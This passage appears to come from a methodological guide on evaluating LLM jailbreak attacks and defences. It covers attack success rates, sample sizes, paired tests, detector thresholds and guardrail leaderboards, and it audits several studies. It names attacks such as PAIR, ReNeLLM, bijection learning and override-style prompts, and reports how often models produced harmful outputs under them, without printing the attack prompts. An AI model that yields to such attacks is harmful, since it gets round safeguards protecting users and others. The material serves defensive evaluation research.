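| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| LlamaGuard | 69% | 58% | 63% |

On security alone, an operator should choose SelfReminder for Llama and LlamaGuard for Mistral, even though the last column suggests that the choice of defence hardly matters. The results don't show which defence would suit the other eight models in the study.

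### What to report besides the mean

*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) tested three defences on ten models: four from Llama, four from Mistral and two from OpenAI. It used four attacks with 500 prompts each. The table summarises the results for ReNeLLM. Goal prioritisation is a prompt that tells the model to put safety first.

| Defence | Mean ASR | Highest ASR on any model | Mean gain | Range of gains | Standard deviation of gains |
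|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 95% | | | |
| Goal prioritisation | 38% | 82% | 37 points | 5 to 76 | 25 |
| LlamaGuard | 29% | 56% | 46 points | 33 to 76 | 13 |
| SmoothLLM | 53% | 62% | 22 points | −9 to 43 | 15 |

Goal prioritisation has a lower mean attack success rate (ASR) than SmoothLLM but a higher worst case. It cut the ASR from 52% to 1% on GPT-4-Turbo, but only from 87% to 82% on version 0.3 of Mistral-7B. SmoothLLM raised the ASR on GPT-4-Turbo from 52% to 61%, although Wei and colleagues write that all the defences reduced it. With 500 prompts in each run, random variation in the choice of prompts would rarely produce a rise that large.

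Studies should therefore report the result for every model, followed by the mean, the worst case and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. The mean also depends on which models are included. Without the four Mistral models, goal prioritisation's mean gain would be 54 points instead of 37.

Researchers also have to state which runs a mean includes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. With a judge that looks for refusal phrases, the mean ASR was 68.3% over the eight attacks and 62.1% when plain requests were also included.

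### Tested models and models in general

The statement "Goal prioritisation cut ReNeLLM's success rate by an average of 37 points on these ten models" is about the tested models, and using more prompts makes the estimate more precise. With 500 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±1.6 points if all the answers were independent.

"Goal prioritisation cuts ReNeLLM's success rate by about 37 points" is a claim about models in general, and its sample size is ten, however many prompts each model received. The interval now depends on how much the gain varies between models:

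mean gain ± 2.26 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of models) = 37 ± 2.26 × 25 ÷ √10 ≈ 37 ± 18 points.

The 2.26 is the value for ten models and grows as the number of models falls. Doubling the prompts would barely narrow this interval.

Even ±18 points is too narrow, because models from one family tend to behave alike. The mean gain was 49 points on the Llama models, 13 on the Mistral models and 64 on the OpenAI models. If each family counts as one observation, the same calculation gives an interval from −24 to 107 points, which rules out almost nothing. The formula also assumes a random sample of models, but researchers usually pick popular or affordable ones.

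A study of three models can be very useful to people who run those models, but its title and abstract shouldn't imply that it covers others.

### Are larger or newer models safer?

Wei and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using a larger model or a newer version. These are the attack success rates they reported without a defence for six of the ten models.

| Model | CipherChat | GPTFuzzer | Jailbroken | ReNeLLM |
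|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 16% | 12% | 52% |
| Llama-2-70B | 1% | 35% | 15% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 89% | 28% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 41% | 30% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83% | 39% | 30% | 95% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71% | 44% | 15% | 52% |

The larger Llama 2 did worse than the smaller one against three of the four attacks. Its average attack success rate is still lower, at 28% compared with 39%, entirely because it refused almost every CipherChat prompt. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to follow a complicated attack, while a large one may be better at recognising a disguised request. In the Llama 3.1 pair, the larger model did much better against GPTFuzzer and about the same against the rest.

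The newer Llama models were less safe in seven of eight comparisons with Llama 2 models of similar size. Wei and colleagues write that Llama 2 was safer against every attack, but CipherChat succeeded more often on Llama-2-7B than on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4-Turbo was safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo against three of four attacks.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a larger or newer model is always safer. Showing that size has no effect on average would take more evidence, because the size comparison relies mainly on two pairs of models from one company.

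Xu and colleagues' results are more favourable to newer models. The four models they class as older had a mean ASR of 55%, compared with 37% for the other six. Four of the newer models averaged between 17% and 35%, but DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B both averaged about 62%, the same as Mistral-7B, a much smaller and older model. With so few models and such a wide spread, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about −4 to 40 points.

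### How many requests a comparison needs

Researchers often plan for a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To compare success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from two separate sets of requests, each set then needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Detecting a fall from 15% to 10% therefore requires 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680 requests in each set.

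| ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Requests in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 90 |
| 30% | 20% | 290 |
| 15% | 10% | 680 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

Many benchmarks use about 100 requests, which is enough to detect only differences like the one in the first row. The number of requests needed rises quickly for robust models because few attacks succeed against them, which leaves a defence few to stop.

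Small samples are especially misleading when a study reports zero. Suppose that a defence blocks none of ten harmless requests. A defence with a false positive rate (FPR) of 26% would also pass all ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with an FPR of up to 26%. After *n* harmless requests with no false positives, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

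Claiming an FPR below 1% requires about 300 harmless requests with no false positives, or about 470 with one. Claiming an FPR below 0.05% requires about 6,000 with no false positives.

### Using the same requests with and without the defence

A comparison needs fewer requests if both runs use the same ones, because some requests are easier to answer harmfully than others and a paired comparison cancels out much of that variation. What matters is how many labels change. If 7% of outputs change from harmful to safe and 2% change from safe to harmful, the ASR still falls by five points, but the number of requests needed is about

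7.84 × (0.07 + 0.02) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 280.

Pairing saves fewer requests when a defence changes many labels in both directions. RPO changed about 32% of labels in the tests by Hong and colleagues. At that rate, detecting a net change of five percentage points would take about 1,000 requests, even with pairing.

Suppose a study has 300 requests, and the defence changes 21 outputs from harmful to safe and six from safe to harmful. The ASR falls from 15% to 10%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 27 outputs that changed. If the defence had no effect, a change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to six would occur about 0.6% of the time.

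A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the gain:

1. Draw 300 requests at random from the original 300, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each request's two labels together, and calculate the gain for this new sample.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

In this example, the interval is about 1.7 to 8.3 points. Drawing the two sets of labels separately would give about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so an analyst who ignored the pairing might conclude that the defence had no clear effect.

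When the bootstrap is used on several models, each draw of a request should include its labels for all of them, because a request that succeeds on one model is more likely to succeed on another. Near-identical requests should also be drawn together. To support a claim about models in general, the bootstrap must also draw models at random, which works poorly with only a few. The bootstrap also fails when a study finds no false positives, because every new sample contains none and the interval is 0% to 0%. The 3 ÷ *n* rule is better in that case.

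Other teams can do these calculations only if they can match the outputs. Hong and colleagues have published the outputs from their main experiment, with the labels and an identifier for each request.

### When a study makes many comparisons

Wei and colleagues tested ten models with four attacks and three defences, which gives 120 comparisons between a defended and an undefended system. Even if no defence had any effect, about six comparisons would appear to show one at a 5% significance threshold.

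The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.0004. The result in the 300-request example, with a probability of 0.6%, would no longer count as significant. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 690 paired requests instead of 280.

Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest probability with 0.05 ÷ 120, the next with 0.05 ÷ 119, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to keep the expected share of findings that are false below a chosen level, such as 5%. It is useful for searching many combinations for ones worth testing again, but Holm's method is better suited to a few main claims. Choosing one or two main comparisons before the experiment avoids most of the problem.

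Picking out the worst result also exaggerates differences between models. Suppose ten models all have a true ASR of 10% and each receives 100 requests. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 15% on average. Retesting the worst-looking model on new requests shows how much of its result was bad luck.

### Repeated runs

Most deployed models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

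Suppose that two models both have an ASR of 20% when each request gets one answer. The first always answers the same 20 requests out of 100, while the second has a 20% chance of answering any request. The difference shows up only in repeated runs. After ten attempts at each request, the first model has still answered 20% of them, but the second has answered about 89% at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect on two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests went from almost no chance to a small one, which raises the chance of at least one success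 over many attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent Llama 2-7B plain requests, with no attack. With one answer per request, none of the 50 requests succeeded, which would have made the model look perfectly safe. With 100 answers per request, a judge based on StrongREJECT's instructions found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check gave about 42%.

Extra answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, a request with 100 safe answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Collecting more answers per request also doesn't replace testing more requests. Nguyen and colleagues had 5,000 answers but only 50 requests, so the interval around their 50% is still about ±14 points.

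The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack in the same study succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five answers per prompt and cut rewriting from five searches to one, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Both gaps are larger than chance in the choice of 50 requests would normally produce, but they didn't repeat the complete experiment and don't claim statistical significance.

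Repeating the complete experiment matters because a confidence interval over requests reflects only the variation between requests. Xu and colleagues give two success rates for PAIR on Mistral-7B, 79.5% and 96%, without explaining the difference. With 200 requests, the interval around the first is only about ±6 points. A team that can't repeat everything can rerun a random selection of combinations of attack, defence and model from start to finish, including the search for attack prompts.

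### Different settings of the same attack

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that studies should test an attack with many settings and report the whole range of results. They ran PAIR with nine combinations of prompt template and number of revisions. They also ran bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples, with 36 combinations of settings. They tested both attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench.

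They propose two measures. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure shows how far the best setting is from the average:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR.

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
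| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

The results support their main argument. A study that used only the best setting for Llama would report an ASR of 17%, although for 43% of requests, at least one of the 36 settings worked.

Both measures need careful interpretation, however. Variant sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers include. For bijection learning on Mistral, 15 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Keeping only the six settings in the most successful group would lower the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.19. By the paper's definition, those six settings leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they don't encode the request. The 81% may therefore be closer to Mistral's clean ASR than to the success rate of a code.

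As with ABJAttack's four helper models, some of the union coverage may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety. Models being compared should each get the same list of settings and number of attempts, because a single setting tuned on one model could make the others look safer than they are.

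## Combining security, usability and cost in one comparison

The defence with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) is rarely also the fastest and the least disruptive to ordinary users. Choosing between defences therefore requires combining several measures, and there are four common ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Table with no overall score | List every measure for every defence | Readers run different services and will choose for themselves |
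| Minimum requirements, then a ranking | Discard defences that miss a limit, and rank the rest on one measure | Law, contracts or hardware fix some limits in advance |
| Trade-off frontier | Discard any defence that is no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one | Nobody has agreed on weights, but the list is too long |
| Weighted score or expected cost | Turn all the measures into one number | One operator can estimate how common attacks are and what each failure costs |

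None of these methods gives a fair result if researchers set one detector to be strict and another to be lenient.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

An operator can move a detector's threshold, so each detector has a whole range of possible results. Two imaginary detectors show why this matters.

| FPR | Attacks that detector A catches | Attacks that detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
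| 0.1% | 40% | 10% |
| 1% | 55% | 50% |
| 5% | 65% | 90% |

Detector A gives very high scores to one common type of attack but misses most others. Detector B gives slightly raised scores to nearly all attacks, but also to some harmless requests. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, both detectors flag about 100 harmless requests, and A catches 40 attacks while B catches 10. At 5%, both flag about 5,000 harmless requests, and B catches 90 attacks while A catches 65. A chatbot that refuses every flagged request should use A, but B might be better for a service that sends flagged requests to a second check.

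A ROC curve plots the detection rate at every FPR, and the curves for A and B would cross. Many papers report only the area under the curve, which doesn't show whether two curves cross. FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the graph's width, so B would probably have the larger area even though A is better for the chatbot.

The ranking of real detectors can also depend on which range of FPRs is measured. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares two prompt injection detectors, one built on DeBERTa and one on a smaller model, DistilBERT. DeBERTa scores slightly higher on a measure that covers all thresholds (0.9985 compared with 0.9979), but DistilBERT scores clearly higher for FPRs below 10% (0.937 compared with 0.850).

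DistilBERT still looks worse at the thresholds used in the study. If one request in 1,000 is an injection, 3.8% of the requests it flags would be real attacks, compared with 7.0% for DeBERTa. That is about 25 false alarms for each attack DistilBERT catches and 13 for each attack DeBERTa catches. The difference may come from the choice of threshold rather than the detectors themselves.

A default threshold can also work badly on new data. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard at its default setting, where it detected 22.8% of attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Meta had reported 71% and 1% on its own data. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a detector called Jev separated attacks from harmless text better than two versions of PromptGuard, but it missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold. With the FPR fixed at 1%, the methods in that study caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks,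 compared with the 1% that would be caught by flagging 1% of requests at random.

Researchers also have to decide which data to use for setting the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets each detector's threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set the thresholds for an FPR of at most 1%, and tests on the rest. This is closer to real use, but with only 100 queries, a threshold that flags one of them could have a true FPR of nearly 5%, so researchers also need to report the FPR on the test data.

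Sometimes no threshold meets the target. In *PIDS-Bench*, the DeBERTa detector's FPR on harmless inputs chosen to be difficult was at least 15.5% at every threshold where it caught at least half of the attacks.

A benchmark can report the whole curve or a few points on it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, along with measures that cover all thresholds. Adding a rate of 0.1% would be useful for public chatbots, although measuring it takes thousands of harmless requests.

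### Minimum requirements, then a ranking

Hong and colleagues ran nine defences on five open models. These defences are a good test of the other methods. The middle columns give changes on harmless tasks, in percentage points.

| Defence | Defended ASR | FollowBench | IFEval | Multiple choice | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 2.5% | −56.7 | −32.5 | −34.0 | 9.1 |
| PrimeGuard | 6.9% | −11.7 | −9.9 | −4.0 | 23.7 |
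| Input filter | 7.4% | −73.1 | −45.6 | −55.2 | 5.6 |
| Back-translation | 10.3% | −47.6 | −39.2 | −58.7 | 15.1 |
| JailGuard | 17.5% | −21.0 | −19.2 | −11.0 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.5% | −13.0 | −13.9 | +1.4 | 104.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 34.9% | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| GradSafe | 36.8% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −3.0 | 12.1 |
| RPO | 41.2% | −2.0 | −7.2 | −1.8 | 12.8 |

Without a defence, the ASR was about 37.9%.

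Suppose an operator will accept a loss of up to 15 points on each of the two written tests, FollowBench and IFEval. Five defences qualify, and PrimeGuard has the lowest ASR among them, at 6.9%. If the operator also sets a limit of 15 seconds per run, PrimeGuard is too slow, and the best remaining choice is the perplexity filter, with an ASR of 34.9%.

The method is simple to explain, and it prevents a good score on one measure from making up for an unacceptable score on another. However, a small change in a limit can have a very large effect. Lowering the FollowBench limit from 15 points to 11 would also exclude PrimeGuard, by 0.7 points, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Operators should set the limits before they see the results, so that they don't tailor them to a preferred defence, and then check which defences narrowly missed.

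### The trade-off frontier

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of defences that no other defence dominates.

On defended ASR and FollowBench, PrimeGuard dominates the input filter, back-translation, JailGuard and SmoothLLM. The perplexity filter dominates RPO and narrowly dominates having no defence. That leaves four defences on the frontier: the output filter, PrimeGuard, the perplexity filter and GradSafe.

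PrimeGuard and the output filter both seem to belong on the frontier. PrimeGuard stays there if IFEval or the multiple-choice questions replace FollowBench. The output filter has the lowest ASR, 4.4 points below PrimeGuard's. That gap is probably not due to chance, since the confidence intervals Hong and colleagues give for the average gains of GradSafe and RPO extend only about one point either side. However, the filter blocks many good answers, so its place on the frontier is less impressive than it sounds.

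Near the other end of the frontier, the differences that decide which defences are on it are within noise. GradSafe is on the frontier only because it scores 0.3 points higher than the perplexity filter on FollowBench. That difference means nothing, since the study excluded 4.3% of the FollowBench judgments as invalid. With IFEval instead, the perplexity filter dominates GradSafe. SmoothLLM misses the frontier by only 1.3 points on FollowBench. With the multiple-choice questions, it joins the frontier and removes the perplexity filter and GradSafe, but only because of a rise in accuracy too small to mean much.

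Adding latency to the comparison makes the input filter and back-translation candidates again, because the input filter (5.6 seconds) is faster than the output filter, and back-translation (15.1 seconds) is faster than PrimeGuard. Neither speed advantage is a good reason to choose the defence. Many of the input filter's replies are useless, and back-translation's time, unlike PrimeGuard's, includes runs on hosted models.

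The frontier usually grows with each added measure, because a defence can stay on it by being best on just one measure. If all five columns count, only JailGuard and RPO drop off the frontier. It is therefore best to choose two or three measures that matter, and to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

### Expected cost

The frontier doesn't say which of the remaining defences to choose. An operator can do this by estimating how much each defence's failures would cost. If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, and *K* is how many times worse a successful attack is than a failed harmless request, then

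expected cost per request = *a* × ASR × *K* + (1 − *a*) × share of harmless requests that fail because of the defence.

The result is in units of one failed harmless request. Compared with the perplexity filter, PrimeGuard lowers the ASR by 28.0 points and loses 12.1 points more on FollowBench. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, PrimeGuard has the lower expected cost when

0.001 × 0.280 × *K* > 0.999 × 0.121, or *K* > about 430.

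PrimeGuard is therefore the better of the two only if a successful attack is more than about 430 times as bad as a failed harmless request. Repeating this calculation for each neighbouring pair of defences on the frontier gives the best defence for every value of *K*.

| A successful attack is as bad as | Defence with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 160 failed harmless requests | GradSafe |
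| 160 to 430 | Perplexity filter |
| 430 to 10,200 | PrimeGuard |
| More than 10,200 | Output filter |

The boundary at 160 depends on a meaningless 0.3-point difference between GradSafe and the perplexity filter, so the first two rows are effectively one. The boundary at 430 depends on how common attacks are. It falls to about 43 if one request in 100 is an attack and rises to about 4,300 if one in 10,000 is.

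The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- Losing one point on FollowBench means that one more harmless request in 100 fails. A lost point could also mean that several answers became slightly worse.
- The operator's harmless requests are like FollowBench prompts. Using IFEval instead lowers the boundary to about 350, and using the multiple-choice questions lowers it to about 115.
- Attackers use all 20 of the study's attacks equally often and don't adapt. Compared with no defence, PrimeGuard is worthwhile above about 380 on average, but above about 145 if every attacker uses GPTFUZZER, against which it gains 80.8 points.
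- Waiting costs nothing. If each extra second were a thousandth as bad as a failed request, PrimeGuard's extra 22.5 seconds would raise the boundary from 430 to about 510.
- Every successful attack is equally bad, and the operator's model behaves like the average of the five.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because a rude poem and usable instructions for a weapon both count as one success, although no company would consider them equally bad. An operator can calculate the cost separately for each type of harm, but would then need a separate ASR for each type.

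Even so, a rough answer may be enough. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, an operator who thinks a successful attack is 2,000 times as bad as a failed request would choose PrimeGuard on any of the three utility tests. If the choice changes under reasonable assumptions, the operator at least knows which number to measure more accurately.

### A weighted score for 13 guardrails

A weighted score is similar to expected cost, but its weights don't have to represent costs. The main example is the benchmark in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Guardrails here are defences, separate from the model's normal training, that monitor or control its inputs and outputs.

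Wang and colleagues compare guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. They tested 13 versions of nine guardrails against nine jailbreak attacks on Llama-3-8B and the older Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored the outputs, and an attack counted as successful only if its output got the top score of five. They counted false positives on 805 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and 1,000 requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

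Their overall score is the plain average of five measures: ASR, the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, extra delay, extra memory, and the FPR on OR-Bench. Each measure is first rescaled:

rescaled score = (worst guardrail's value − this guardrail's value) ÷ (worst value − best value).

The best guardrail on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The table shows six of the 13 versions, with overall scores calculated from the published rescaled values. The ASRs are averages over the nine attacks.

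| Guardrail | ASR, Llama-3-8B | ASR, Vicuna-13B | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | |
| PromptGuard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.83 |
| LlamaGuard, checking outputs | 22.5% | 50.3% | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend, checking the user's intent | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.79 |
| WildGuard, checking outputs | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.78 |
| GuardReasoner, checking outputs | 14.1% | 19.2% | 0.57 |
| GuardReasoner, checking inputs | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.51 |

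GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before it decides, had the lowest attack success rate on both models. But the version that checks inputs has the lowest overall score of the 13 guardrails, because it is slow, needs a lot of memory and flags many harmless requests. PromptGuard has the highest overall score because it is fast and light. None of the guardrails did well against X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack. On Llama, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against almost all of them, and 64% of the time against GradientCuff, which resisted it best.

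The study also found that WildGuard produced fewer false positives but took longer when it checked the model's answer as well as the input. Its false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from above 10% to below 5%.

### What the overall score hides

The leaderboard has no entry for a model without a guardrail. Such a model would add no delay, memory use or false positives, so it would score about 0.68 and rank seventh out of 14. It would beat both versions of GuardReasoner even though they stop the most attacks, so the score doesn't measure what most buyers want to know.

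The rescaling also makes each guardrail's score depend on which others are in the study. SmoothLLM has the highest mean ASR, 30.3%, which is higher than with no guardrail. This is entirely due to one attack, ActorAttack, which succeeded 22.7% of the time without a guardrail and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. If SmoothLLM were removed, the scale for ASR would change, and LlamaGuard's output version would fall from second place to fourth even though its own results would be the same.

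LlamaGuard's second place is surprising, since it lowers the ASR on Llama by only 1.2 points. The ranking partly reflects how the study counts attacks that pass a guardrail. For guardrails that check inputs, the pass rate seems to include every attack prompt that gets through. For those that check outputs, it equals the ASR for every attack, so it seems to include only harmful outputs that get through. LlamaGuard has almost the same ASR in both positions, but its pass rate is 70.4% when it checks inputs and 22.5% when it checks outputs, because the output figure also counts the model's own refusals as blocked attacks.

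PromptGuard's first place also depends on the model it protects. It let through about 60% of attacks on both Llama and Vicuna, but its ASR was twice as high on Vicuna, which refuses less on its own. The overall scores use the Llama results.

### The case for one number

A single score helps the many buyers who don't have the time or knowledge to weigh five measures. Without a common score, each developer can advertise the measure on which its product does best. A published formula also makes the weights visible. People who read a table without an overall score still weigh the columns, but they don't state their weights, and many probably look only at the ASR.

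The objection is that no set of weights suits every deployment. Weighting five measures equally is still a choice, since it gives delay and memory together twice the weight of false positives. A company with plenty of hardware, whose users don't mind waiting, could reasonably consider only ASR and FPR. If it weighted those two equally, GuardReasoner's output version would rise from near the bottom to first place, with a score of 0.94, and PromptGuard would fall to third, with 0.86. An assistant that has to run on a phone might need the opposite ranking. Wang and colleagues agree that the best guardrail depends on the deployment, and they publish the rescaled measures, so readers can recalculate the scores with other weights.

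The objection is stronger for choosing a defence than for making a shortlist. A leaderboard can still be useful if it includes a no-defence entry, keeps its scale fixed when someone adds a product, and lets readers set their own weights. An average also lets a defence's speed make up for stopping almost no attacks, so an operator should set minimum requirements first and then compare the expected costs of the defences that meet them. For a public benchmark, the full table matters most, because readers can use it to calculate the results of every other method.

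## Auditing a published study and planning a better one

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested five kinds of prompt on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and four defences on two of those models. The study is useful to audit because a small team could run one of its size, and Niloy and Rahaman published their code and data and stated many of the study's weaknesses.

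### The design and the results

The five kinds of prompt were direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the safety instructions, and obfuscation, which encodes or disguises the text. Each of the seven models answered 50 prompts of each kind once, which gives 7 × 5 × 50 = 1,750 outputs. Direct requests involve no attack, so their success rate is the clean ASR.

The main judge was Phi-4-14B, which labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The first two labels counted as success. A second judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise.

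| Model | Direct | Hypothetical | Obfuscation | All five kinds | All five, fully harmful only | All five, phrase judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 94% | 72% | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 82% | 60% | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 66% | 62% | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 56% | 56% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 32% | 62% | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
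| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 26% | 60% | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 18% | 64% | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

The defence tests used the first ten obfuscation prompts and the first ten role-play prompts, and only the phrase judge scored them. These are the numbers of successes out of 20.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | |
| Keyword blacklist | 7 | 5 | 0% |
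| Self-reminder (a safety instruction in the system prompt) | 2 | 1 | Not measured |
| Paraphrase (the model rewrites the prompt first) | 12 | 1 | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Niloy and Rahaman call the defence results provisional. They also disclose that they have not checked either judge against human labels, that they ran each prompt once without a fixed seed, and that they decided after seeing the results to count partly harmful replies.

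### How an apostrophe changed the ranking

The phrase judge searches for refusals such as "I can't help". Some models write "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which a program treats as a different character from a straight one, so the judge counted those refusals as successful attacks. This made Llama-3.1-8B look like the most vulnerable of the seven models, with an attack success rate of 40.8%. Under the main judge, its rate was 18.4%, the second lowest.

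The phrase judge's result was 22.4 points lower than the main judge's on Mistral-7B and 22.4 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. The Mistral result may be low because the model often added a warning containing a listed phrase to a harmful answer. These differences partly cancel out, so the judges' averages over all seven models are close, at 27.0% and 29.1%, and a reader who saw only the averages would think the judges agreed.

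The phrase judge also counts most confused replies to encoded requests as successes, because they are long enough and contain no refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, their phrase judge gave an ASR of 96.0%, compared with 2.7% from a language model with a detailed rubric. They read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

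The main judge is probably better, but it received only the first 500 characters of each reply. Replies could be up to 512 tokens, very roughly 2,000 characters. "Partly harmful" includes harmful answers with incomplete detail, and cutting off a long answer makes it incomplete. Some replies labelled partly harmful may therefore have been fully harmful, while others may have contained nothing useful. The judge gave this label to 464 of the 509 successes, so the results depend heavily on it.

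Phi-4 was also one of the seven tested models, so it judged its own replies. Its ratings show no obvious bias in its own favour, since its replies had the second-highest rate of fully harmful ratings. A judge from outside the sample would still be better.

### Conclusions about models and attacks

The finding that the ranking of models depends on the judge still holds, because both judges scored the same runs. The correction about Llama also holds. The phrase judge's scores suggested that Llama-3.1 was much less safe than Llama-3, but Niloy and Rahaman withdrew that claim when the main judge's scores showed almost no difference.

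Mistral-7B is probably the most vulnerable of the seven models. It ranks first under the main judge whether or not partly harmful replies count, and its 31-point lead over the next model is too large to come from the choice of prompts. Only a judge error specific to Mistral could remove that lead.

The claim that obfuscation was the most successful attack is provisional. Its pooled success rate was 62.3%, compared with 53.4% for hypothetical framing, but only 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated prompts were fully harmful. If all the outputs were independent, the margin of error for the 8.9-point gap would be about ±7 points, but the seven models answered the same 50 prompts of each kind, so the true margin is probably larger. Readers also can't tell from the description of the prompts whether each kind contains the same harmful requests, so an attack could look stronger because its requests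 were easier to answer.

Niloy and Rahaman emphasise that obfuscation succeeded at least sometimes on every model, but so did role-play and hypothetical framing in their results. The quickest check would be to have a person read the 464 partly harmful replies, which would take about eight hours at one minute each, although only the first 500 characters of each are available.

The data don't support the claim that model size fails to predict robustness. The correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.64, which suggests that larger models were safer, but with seven models it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with a very strong relationship or none. They do show that size alone doesn't determine how the models rank on safety, since the 3B Llama was safer than the 7B Mistral.

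A sample of 3B to 14B models also covers a narrow range. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compared three models of at most 31 billion weights with five larger ones. Attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points on the smaller models and by 7.6 points on average across all eight, which implies an average increase near zero for the larger five. They call this result tentative because the sample is small.

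### Conclusions about defences

Niloy and Rahaman describe the two models in the defence tests as having high success rates. This is true of Mistral, but Llama-3.1-8B has a high rate only under the phrase judge. The main judge rated one of its 250 replies as fully harmful. Some of its nine "successes" without a defence may have been refusals that the phrase judge missed.

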